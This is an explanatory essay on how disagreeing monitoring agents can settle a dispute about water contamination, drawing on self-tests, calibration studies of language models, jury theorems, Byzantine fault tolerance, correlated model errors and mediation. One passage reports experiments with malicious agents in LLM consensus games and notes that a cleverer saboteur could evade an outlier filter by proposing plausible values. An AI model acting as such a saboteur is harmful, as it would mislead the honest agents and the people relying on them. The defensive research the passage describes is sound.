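Suppose an engineer has established that exactly one of the two agents is faulty, and that it is equally likely to be A or B. Each agent runs a self-test that catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of working agents. The two tests err independently.

Suppose B fails the self-test and A passes. If B is faulty, the probability of this result is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. If A is faulty, the result requires a false alarm in B and a missed fault in A, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The odds are therefore 76 to 1 that B is at fault.

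The last column of the table shows the resulting probability of contamination, assuming a faulty agent's reading carries no information. The right credence is then A's 90% if B is faulty and B's 20% if A is faulty.

| Self-test results | Probability if B is faulty | Probability if A is faulty | Odds that B is at fault | Credence in contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B fails | 76% | 1% | 76 to 1 | 89% |
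| Only A fails | 1% | 76% | 1 to 76 | 21% |
| Both fail | 4% | 4% | even | 55% |
| Both pass | 19% | 19% | even | 55% |

In 77% of cases, exactly one agent fails its self-test, and it is nearly always the faulty one. In the other 23%, both pass or both fail, and the two agents remain equally likely to be the faulty one. If both fail, one of the failures must be a false alarm, because only one sensor is faulty here.

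When the odds stay even, the 55% credence is also the average of the agents' original credences. Averaging wasted information when both tests worked, but it gives the right answer when one of the two readings carries no information and nobody knows which. At a threshold of 50%, the agents should close the tank unless only A fails its self-test.

Both agents need to run the test. If only B ran it and passed, the odds would move to almost 5 to 1 that A was at fault, because there would be evidence that B is sound and none about A. When the first results leave the odds even, the agents can run a second, different test. If it has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, only about 5% of disputes will end in a tie on both tests. Repeating the original test may help much less, since it is likely to miss the same fault again.

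### When the test relies on the faulty part

The 80% catch rate is an average over many kinds of fault. If a fault lies in a part that the self-test uses, a faulty agent may pass 95% of the time, as often as a sound one. Both agents would then pass in 90% of disputes, and no combination of results would change the odds of which agent is faulty. An operator who saw two passes might be reassured for no good reason.

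Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describes a car with a fault of this kind. The car wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car without colliding. It knows that red cars are hasty and blue cars are slow. If the oncoming car is hasty, it will already have passed and the turn is safe. If it is slow, turning will cause a collision. But the turning car's sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and the car trusts it. Its reasoning is sound, but it sees an approaching red car as blue and gives up a safe turn, and it sees an approaching blue car as red and turns into that car's path.

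Looking again would not help this car, because its colour sensor would report the same wrong colour. Checking its beliefs for contradictions would not help either, because they are consistent. The car might have noticed the fault from the other car's speed, but in Rakow's running example its distance sensor is also broken. It needs a reference that does not depend on the colour sensor, such as a panel whose colour an engineer has recorded.

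Rakow also considers an engineer who knows about the fault but, instead of repairing the sensor, adds a rule that reverses the car's choices. The car then does better, although its actions make no sense given what it believes. If somebody later repaired the sensor without removing the rule, every decision would be wrong again.

In another version of the example, the sensor swaps colours only at a distance. As the cars approach each other, the oncoming car seems to change from red to blue. The observing car is convinced that an oncoming car cannot change type, so it rejects the earlier reading and corrects its belief in time. The inconsistency exposes a fault that a reference check might miss, because a technician who held a red card just in front of the sensor would find nothing wrong. B's sensor could also read correctly on the bench and fail in cold water, so B should run its reference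 samples under the conditions in which it took the disputed reading.

An agent can more easily deal with a fault that visibly cuts off its information. Bringsjord and colleagues asked a robot called PERI.2 to solve a puzzle by placing nine coloured shapes on a board according to visual clues. When a fog machine hid three of the clues, the robot could not prove where the pieces belonged, so it lacked the knowledge it needed to act.

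In a simulation by Bringsjord and colleagues, three machines inspect a building that may contain a bomb, and a fourth weighs their reports. A high-altitude drone sees only the building, and a dust cloud blocks a second drone's camera, so the fourth machine remains neutral about the threat. Radar then detects two men around a device, and the fourth machine judges a threat more likely than not. When the dust clears, the camera shows that the device is a car engine, and the fourth machine concludes that a threat is unlikely.

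Their logic also holds any belief based on perception one level below certainty, so later evidence can overturn it. This is sensible, but it applies equally to every perception, so it would not have led Rakow's car to doubt its colour sensor in particular. Fog and dust leave a gap where the agent expected information, but the colour-swapping sensor leaves none because its readings are clear, though wrong.

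### Language models that review their own answers

When a language model makes a reasoning mistake, it can only look for the mistake using the same reasoning that produced it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could find their own errors. They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer, and then asked it to answer again using the review, for up to two rounds.

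All the models did worse after reviewing their work. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, mainly because the wrong options looked relevant and the request for a review may have nudged the model towards choosing a different one. Earlier researchers had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to stop the review as soon as the model was right, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%, but an agent that already had the correct answers would not need to review its work.

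More recent results are better, though uneven. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers without outside help. With the models' results pooled, the second answers were better than the first on every set of tasks. The gains were largest on logic problems that required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a long formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. The table compares these problems with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where a model has no simple way to check its answer. All figures are percentages of the full set of questions.

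| Model and task | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, exam | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, exam | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

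On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers. Its score still rose because so many of its first answers were wrong. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors. On the logic problems, the same model fixed most of its mistakes and kept all its right answers.

Stav and colleagues used different tasks from those used in 2023, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from better models. The results do suggest which checks A and B should leave to self-review. An agent can reliably check whether it multiplied the likelihood ratios correctly, or whether a sample's timestamp is from before the tank was flushed. It is less likely to gain from looking again at an ambiguous photograph of a culture plate.

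*AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning more successfully once they knew where the error was. In a dispute, the other agent can sometimes point to the error by identifying the step it rejects. The paper also mentions SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself over several turns. Longer self-review may not help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point.

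### How well language models know their own reliability

An agent that cannot fix its answer might still recognize that the answer is doubtful. If it does, opposition from an equal should usually make it less confident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this with ten models in 60 debates on six policy questions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each speech they privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two stated chances should add up to about 100%.

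The models' average confidence of winning was 72.9% after their opening speeches, before they saw any opposing argument. It rose to 83.3% by the end, so the two sides' estimates added up to 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident. When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

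A debater can reasonably become more confident if its opponent argues badly, but the average confidence of the two sides should not rise, because whatever improves one side's chances reduces the other's by the same amount. Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won, since their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves. The evidence of overconfidence does not depend on the judges, though, because the two sides' estimates of their chances added up to more than 100% and only one side could win. The experiment does not show how much of the rise came from the task, since the models had to argue for an assigned side and estimated their chance of winning rather than of being right. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are also no longer current. Asking a model to consider why its opponent might win reduced the rise to about 3 percentage points.

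A much stronger recent model was also badly overconfident, this time about its own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. It gave the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open an average probability of 61.7%, but settled only nine (10.3%).

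Khaitan and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect score is 0. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The model scored 0.714, where guessing would score 0.5.

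The forecasts were therefore far too high, but still informative. The model settled two of the 42 conjectures that it rated at 50–59% and three of the eight that it rated at 80–89%. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide which conjectures to try first, and replace the stated probabilities with the observed rates. These rates are rough because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on similar proofs. The model also chose the conjectures itself, and picking problems it considers solvable tends to favor those it has overrated.

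Other recent tests give mixed results on how well models know their own reliability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a more accurate replacement for A will have more trustworthy credences. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six laboratories gave 167 wrong answers in a test where the relevant evidence was buried. The models stated a confidence of about 80% or more in 120 of those answers. No model declined to answer, although the test did not reward declining.

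An operator also should not rely on an agent's account of its own mistakes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to judge an author's age from a piece of writing. One described in detail the error it was prone to, yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged the passages blind. This was one narrow task, but it shows that a model can describe a fault fluently and still have it.

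A model's stated confidence can also depend on how the request for it is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their request without changing its meaning, the models' confidence in the same answers moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 80%, this changed 4–9% of the decisions. *Blind Spots* (2026) reduces such noise by averaging a model's confidence over five requests, and compares the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

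The operator's log of past disputes and laboratory results can show how much to trust A's credences in general, but not whether A is wrong about the tank in dispute. If A and B have both passed their self-tests and still disagree, they need a check from an agent that does not share the parts they may be wrong about.

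## Consulting other agents

When two monitors disagree about the same tank, at least one of them is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which. Engineers know this problem from systems that have two of each component. If two flight computers find that their outputs differ, they can raise an alarm or shut down, but neither has grounds to keep using its own output. A third agent may help determine which one is wrong if self-tests have not.

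### What a third agent adds

Suppose that A and B each judge 80% of contaminated tanks and 80% of clean tanks correctly, and that their errors are independent. They now disagree, so each has a 50% chance of being right. They consult C, which is also right 80% of the time and errs independently of both.

C sides with A 80% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when A is wrong. C's support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds that A is right from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

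A copy of agent A that analyzes the same sample would agree with A whether A was right or wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that A is right stays at 50%, even though the vote is now two to one.

Most real consultants lie somewhere between these cases. When a consultant is closely related to one of the agents, its disagreement with that agent is stronger evidence than its support. Suppose C repeats A's answer half the time and judges independently the other half. C then sides with A 90% of the time when A is right and 60% of the time when A is wrong, so its support raises the probability that A is right only to 60%. But if C sides with B, it cannot have been repeating A, so the probability that B is right rises to 80%, as it would if C were fully independent.

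In the original dispute, A's positive result and B's negative one together gave a 69% probability of contamination. If C runs an independent test with the same error rates as B's, a positive result raises this to 90% and a negative one lowers it to 36%. At an action threshold of 50%, C's result determines whether the agents should close the valve. At a threshold of 10%, they should close it whatever C finds, so they don't need to wait for the result.

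### When a majority is likely to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for larger groups in 1785. His jury theorem has three conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, one of which is right.
- Every member has the same chance of being right, and this chance is above 50%.
- The members err independently.

Under these conditions, the majority in any odd-sized group of three or more is more accurate than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The table shows how often the majority is right for three levels of individual accuracy.

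| Members | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% | 25% |

In the last column, adding members makes the group less accurate. This can happen even if every monitor has a good overall record. Monitors that are right about 80% of all tanks may be right about only 40% of those that contain an unusual strain of bacteria, so a larger group will be more likely to be wrong about those tanks.

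Saidi and colleagues propose consulting a few of the best-placed agents instead of all of them. They rank autonomous systems by measurable qualities, such as a vehicle's viewing angle and its distance from a pedestrian. One vehicle counts as an expert for another only if it is at least as good on every quality, so if one is closer but the other has the better angle, neither counts as an expert for the other. Under their two-expert rule, an agent changes its belief only when two experts contradict it. The agents apply the rule in order, from the best placed to the worst, so if the top two agree, every agent below them ends up with the same belief.

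The worked example has five vehicles at a junction. The three best placed detect a pedestrian on the crossing, while the other two report that the crossing is free. The two-expert rule corrects both mistakes, as would a simple majority. A three-expert rule corrects them under only one of the three possible rankings, because three experts agree less often than two.

In simulations of 20 systems whose beliefs were wrong 52.7% of the time before they consulted one another, the two-expert rule corrected many errors and introduced few (50.8% against 2%), while majority voting corrected few and introduced many (8% against 50%). Majority voting did badly because the average member was wrong more often than right (see the last column of the table), so Condorcet's second condition failed. In a group where no member was wrong more than 22% of the time, majority voting beat the two-expert rule. When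 nearly all members were wrong most of the time, every rule introduced more errors than it corrected.

Saidi and colleagues generated the errors at random and assumed that better-placed systems make fewer of them. Their simulations therefore do not show what happens when the two experts are prone to the same errors, as two cameras facing the same low sun might be.

If the agents know each other's error rates and err independently, they can multiply their likelihood ratios to give each agent its proper weight, instead of choosing between experts and majorities. Two agreeing agents that are each right 80% of the time have combined odds of 16 to 1. They outweigh one opponent that is right 90% of the time (9 to 1), but not one that is right 95% of the time (19 to 1).

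### How many faulty agents a group can tolerate

How often an agent makes an ordinary misreading is fairly predictable from its record, but a broken agent may do anything. Computer scientists have therefore worked out how large a group must be, depending on its task, to cope with *t* faulty members whatever they do.

In 1967, Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien studied machines whose units test one another. A sound unit's verdict is always correct, while a faulty unit's verdict may be anything. An observer has to identify the faulty units from all the verdicts. If up to *t* units may be faulty, the machine needs at least 2*t* + 1 units for this to be possible.

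Two units are too few to locate one fault, but three are enough if they all test each other. If there are only two, A and B, and each reports that the other is faulty, either could be right. The same problem arises when *t* of 2*t* units may be faulty, because each half could pass its own members and fail the other half. In a group of 2*t* + 1 that all test each other, the sound units form a set of at least *t* + 1 that pass one another. Any set of that size whose members all pass one another contains at least one sound unit, and since its verdicts are correct, the rest of the set must be sound too.

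A harder task is Byzantine agreement, named after a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some may be traitors. The sound agents must end up with the same value, even though they have no common observer and a faulty agent can send different messages to different recipients. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical result that tolerating *t* faulty agents takes at least 3*t* + 1 agents and at least *t* + 1 rounds of messages.

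To see why three agents are too few, suppose C reports its reading to A and B, who then compare what they heard. If C is sound, they must adopt the reading it sent. Now suppose C is faulty and tells A "contaminated" and B "clean". B tells A that C said "clean". A can't tell whether C sent two different messages or B is lying about what it received. Since C might be sound and B lying, A has to adopt "contaminated". By the same reasoning, B has to adopt "clean", so two sound agents end up with different values.

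Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. A, B and D each collect three versions of C's report, one directly from C and two relayed by the others, and adopt the most common. If C is the faulty agent, the other three relay honestly, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same answer. If C is sound and one of the others lies, each sound recipient has two true versions out of three and so adopts the true one.

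Mutual testing needs fewer agents because all the verdicts go into one record, so a faulty unit cannot report different results to different agents. An operator can get much of this advantage by having A, B and C write their readings to a log that none of them can alter. Preparata and his colleagues also assumed that a sound unit's tests always give the right result, but the self-tests described earlier are not that reliable.

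Meeting the Byzantine bound ensures that the non-faulty agents can agree on a value, but not that the value describes the water accurately. Both bounds also require somebody to decide in advance how many agents might fail at once.

### Errors that agents share

Several teams can write the same program separately in the hope that their errors will be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version handled more than 99% of a million test inputs correctly, and six never failed. But separate programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult, so at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced.

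A vote among physical sensors can also fail when a shared cause affects most of them. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which shows how close it is to stalling. French investigators concluded that water had got into two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier. The water froze in flight and blocked both sensors at nearly the same angle. Because these two agreed, the flight computers rejected the third, which was the only one working. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its protection against stalling. The protection relied on the blocked sensors and did not activate, and the crew lost control.

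With three sensors, two working ones can outvote a faulty one. The designers had no reason to expect two sensors to develop identical faults by chance, but a single rinse caused both faults.

Language models are prone to shared errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

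Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The models are no longer current, but the pattern suggests that an agent that replaces its consultant with a more accurate one could get a less independent opinion.

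Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly, and each question has one right option and three wrong ones. If the models err independently and choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. This falls to 96% if they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, and to 87% if they also fail on exactly the same questions.

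Shared errors affect judges too. Kim and colleagues had some of the models mark the others' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves. If A and B ask another agent to choose between their answers, it may likewise favour the agent whose mistakes it shares.

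Two agents that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question necessarily give the same answer, so an operator can check the log to see how often they misjudge the same tanks. If A and C have each misjudged 20 of 100 tanks, independent errors would lead both to misjudge about four of the same tanks. If they have both misjudged 15 of the same tanks, C's support in a dispute raises the probability that A is right from 50% to only about 56%, instead of the 80% expected with independent errors. A consultant that uses a different kind of sensor, takes its own sample and runs different software is likely to be more useful than another good copy of A.

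### Majorities that contradict themselves

A and B may want to consult the others about the reasons for their disagreement as well as the conclusion they dispute. A majority vote on each claim can then produce a contradiction, even if every agent is consistent.

Suppose three agents accept that the tank is contaminated if bacteria have entered it and the chlorine has failed, and not otherwise. They vote as follows:

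| Agent | Have bacteria entered? | Has the chlorine failed? | Is the tank contaminated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions for contamination, but a majority also denies that the tank is contaminated, so the group's view is inconsistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can work for every combination of consistent individual views, treat all agents alike and all claims alike, and always return a complete and consistent group view.

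Votes on arguments run into the same difficulty. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2017) show in *Judgement aggregation in multi-agent argumentation* that when agents each classify the arguments in a dispute as accepted, rejected or undecided, taking the most common verdict on each argument can give a combination that no rational agent would hold. They prove further impossibility results, but also find restrictions on how the arguments attack one another under which the method is safe.

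The group can avoid contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. In the example, the first method closes the tank and the second leaves it open. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions detects the contamination 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 70% of the time. When only one condition holds, voting on the conditions raises a false alarm 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. An operator who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm should therefore have the agents vote on the conditions.

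Averaging credences also avoids contradiction, because the average of several coherent sets of probabilities is coherent. But it discards information, as it did when A and B averaged their credences and got 55%.

### Mediators and adjudicators

A consultant might help without voting, by supplying a fact that neither side has. *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) describes a mediator that works in rounds. It collects knowledge privately from each side, adds its own, and tries to construct a solution. If both sides accept the proposal, the dispute is over. If both reject it, the mediator records their reasons and tries again. If only one rejects it, the two sides negotiate changes to it. Mediation fails when the mediator has no solution and a round has produced no new information.

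In one example, one agent wants to hang a picture and another wants to hang a mirror. Each believes it needs a hammer and a nail, but between them they have only one of each, plus a spare screw. A mediator has a screwdriver and knows that a screw will hold a mirror. Once it shares the screwdriver and this knowledge, the second agent can use the screw for the mirror and leave the nail for the picture.

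That dispute is about goals and tools, but a similar mediator could help with conflicting beliefs. It might know that an internal wall keeps fresh inflow on one side of the tank for several hours. Since A and B sampled on different sides, both could have read their samples correctly. They would then need to replace "the tank is contaminated" with a claim about each side.

A weakness of using the design this way is that the agents accept whatever the mediator tells them. If the mediator has an outdated plan of the tank, it will lead A and B to agree on something false. The agents should instead check the mediator's information where they can and assign it a likelihood ratio, as they would for any other report.

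An adjudicator goes further than a mediator by weighing the reports and reaching its own conclusion. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose an artificial adjudicator that receives conflicting reports over time and makes a recommendation to people. They argue that it escapes the impossibility results about voting because it receives the other agents' arguments as well as their conclusions, and may overrule them. They compare it to a "philosopher king". Because the agents are no longer treated equally, the result depends on how well the adjudicator weighs arguments.

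Under their formal rule, roughly, the adjudicator finds one claim more reasonable than another if it thinks more agents believe it, so the rule involves little weighing. They illustrate this with an earlier version of the building inspection in which a suspected bomb turned out to be a car engine. In this version, a military squad wants to know whether destroying the building would be ethically acceptable, which depends on whether it contains attackers and no civilians. The radar mistakes the engine for a weapon, which counts in favour of the attack. A high-altitude drone detects nobody, and a low-altitude drone identifies the two people inside as civilians, which both count against it. The adjudicator concludes, by two to one, that the attack is not acceptable.

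The conclusion is right, but one of the two votes for it rests on a mistake. The high-altitude drone believed the building was empty, but both other machines had seen people inside. An adjudicator that examined the reasons would have discarded that vote and been left with a tie. It would then have had to decide the question that mattered, whether a camera's view through a window was better evidence than radar. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented only part of the reasoning.

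### Whether groups of language models reach agreement

Several tests from 2026 examine how well language models agree when they have no shared evidence to discuss. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers between 0 and 50 and asked them to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. The groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. In most of the failed runs, the agents reached the 50-round limit without settling.

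Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, while Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% compared with 33.3%). Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Anand and Pappas added malicious agents to a similar game with a small Llama model. The group met the Byzantine bound, so a suitable procedure could have guaranteed agreement, but the models often failed to find one. With 15 honest and two malicious agents, the honest ones agreed in one of ten trials. The researchers then had each honest agent ignore the two highest and two lowest numbers it received, and they agreed in all ten trials.

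This filter suited the test because the malicious agents pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could propose values inside the honest range. The filter would also be risky for credences about the tank. If one monitor had a laboratory culture and reported 99% while the others reported about 30%, the filter would discard the report based on the best evidence.

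Agents running on a stronger model reach agreement more often. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes games in which 36 agents in a network each chose red or blue. They earned money only if all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds, and half would earn more from red and half from blue. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games (72%), and six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160 (8%). The totals are not directly comparable, because the open models also played under conditions that GPT-5.6 Sol did not, but the difference is large. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in every game where the agents were in tight clusters and could not send messages.

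According to Jones and colleagues, the model succeeded partly because it gave up its preferred colour more readily to follow the majority of its neighbours. This is useful when agents only need to agree, whichever option they choose. But when they must judge whether water is safe, an agent that follows its neighbours is partly repeating their answers, so its vote adds less evidence.

A group may also drift towards an answer that little evidence supports. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models change their credence in a claim after hearing a peer's. The models sometimes moved past the peer's credence and sometimes away from it, whereas averaging would always have put them between the two. Many exchanges also shifted the group's average credence slightly in one direction, and such shifts accumulate. If the average rises by half a percentage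 point at each step, a group that starts at 20% reaches 100% after 160 steps.

Dhayalkar used the measured rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the populations became confident of false claims, almost regardless of which agents were connected. The models have at most 9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. But it shows that consulting more agents of the same kind, or changing who talks to whom, may not help if every exchange has the same bias.

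### Consultation without checking

Medicine is a closer parallel to the tank, because the agents have evidence to examine and their answers can be right or wrong. Developers have built systems in which language models play different specialists and consult one another about a case. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 cases from medical question sets, some with images. Consultation improved accuracy for some combinations of model and question set, but many groups scored lower than a single strong model.

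To find out why, the researchers had an AI auditor check the agents' conversations for ten kinds of failure. The table lists some of these and the share of cases in which each occurred at least once.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| An agent does not use the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.73% |
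| The final answer relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| An agent reports a finding that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| The summary ignores a contradiction between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| A wrong majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% |

The auditor somewhat overreported failures. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked, and found six failures among 200 items the auditor had passed. The percentages are therefore approximate, but a modest error rate could not account for the first figure.

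In one case, an agent identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, on a scan. Two others judged them normal, and the system reported the majority's answer, which was wrong. In another case, three specialists chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging a cancer, and the agent summarizing their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. As with the high-altitude drone, counting the agents' conclusions hid a disagreement about their reasons.

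More rounds did not fix this. The share of summaries that relied on an agent's role rose from 35% in the first round to 69% in the third, and the suppression of correct minorities rose from about 4% to between 17% and 19% in later rounds. Some of the rise may come from selection, since cases that reach a third round are probably harder. Still, later agents often responded to what the others had written without returning to the scan or the patient's notes, so their agreement was not based on a second examination.

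Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the distribution of votes, the minority's reasons and any unresolved contradictions along with the final answer. The agents at the tank, A and B, can also keep C's answer independent by asking it to take its own sample and record its credence before they reveal theirs, so that it cannot simply repeat either of them. Afterwards, they can share their readings and arguments for C to compare with its own evidence.

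## When a disagreement counts as irresolvable

Suppose A and B have exchanged arguments, tested their sensors and consulted C, and they still want the valve in different positions. They could go on looking for something that would settle the matter, or they could stop and hand the decision to people. To choose, they need a criterion for when a disagreement is irresolvable. Four are worth considering:

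- The agents have taken every permitted step.
- No further message would change either agent's mind.
- No evidence they can obtain would bring them together.
- They share no standard for weighing evidence.

### When the permitted steps run out

This criterion is the easiest to check, because an operator can list the steps in advance and the agents can log each one. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) gives a formal version for agents that argue. Each agent privately holds arguments that attack or support one another, and uses them to calculate a strength between 0 and 1 for the disputed claim. The agent is for the claim if the strength is above 0.5, against it if below, and neutral at 0.5. An exchange starts with at least two agents taking different stances. In each turn, an agent may add an attack or a support, which the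 others learn. The exchange is resolved if it ends at the first step where all the stances match. It is unresolved if they never match, for example because every agent declines to add anything more.

This definition describes a conversation, and the same disagreement can produce a resolved conversation or an unresolved one. In a worked example, a machine rejects a claim that a human accepts. The machine gives the claim a starting strength of 0.7, but it knows an argument against it with a strength of 0.92 and one in favour with a strength of 0.4. It lowers the 0.7 in proportion to the difference:

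0.7 × (1 − (0.92 − 0.4)) = 0.336

The human has two arguments left. The first weakens the machine's objection from 0.92 to 0.8, which raises the claim only to 0.42, so the machine still rejects it. The second strengthens the supporting argument from 0.4 to 0.7, which raises the claim to 0.546 and changes the machine's stance. A human who simply picks the stronger argument will pick the first, while one who works out how each argument would affect the claim will pick the second. By the same formula, using both would raise the claim to 0.63, so a conversation that stops after the first argument is unresolved even though one more turn would resolve it.

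Rago and colleagues also simulated 1,000 exchanges for each of several combinations of behaviour. The lowest share of exchanges ending in agreement was 5.3%, when the machine offered a few direct arguments to a silent human with a strong bias against new arguments. The highest was 55.5%, when both sides argued and the machine gave every argument it heard the maximum starting strength. In that combination, the machine persuaded the human in only about 20% of the resolved cases. The simulated claims were neither true nor false, so these figures do not measure accuracy.

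Running out of steps is a reason to stop, but by itself it is a poor definition of an irresolvable disagreement. Under that definition, most disagreements between A and B would be irresolvable if the operator allowed them only one message each. Agents that choose their arguments badly can also use up many steps without making progress.

### When no message would change either agent's mind

Under a stricter criterion, a disagreement is irresolvable only if nothing the agents could still tell each other would change anyone's mind. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulates groups that choose among three options. Two subgroups have opposed interests, and the third option is second best for everyone. Members start with some of the arguments and pass them on one at a time. A run ends when everyone prefers the same option, or when no combination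 of arguments could change anyone's conviction.

With full information the subgroups would prefer different options, so any consensus in this model comes from ignorance. How members argue affects whether they reach one. "Advocates" argue for whatever they currently prefer. "Diplomats" do too, but switch to their second choice when the listener seems to gain least from their first. Diplomats reach consensus more readily when members start with accurate views of their own interests, and advocates do so when members start with inaccurate ones. The model concerns preferences, whereas A and B dispute one fact about the water, but two monitors can also agree out of ignorance early in a conversation, because neither has yet mentioned the evidence that would divide them.

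A and B cannot apply this rule as easily as somebody running a simulation can, because neither knows what else the other could say. If they have announced only their credences, as the agents that each saw one valve did, they may still have decisive evidence to share.

The criterion also counts some disagreements as irresolvable when they are not. For example, the agents that started at 50% and 10% reached 69% and 20% after sharing the same two readings. Unless they can trace where their different priors came from, neither can tell the other anything unpredictable, so the criterion counts their disagreement as irresolvable. But they could still resolve it by testing the water again.

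### When no obtainable evidence would bring the agents together

The table shows how further readings from A's test would affect these agents. In the last column, B is instead certain that A's instrument reads positive whatever the water contains.

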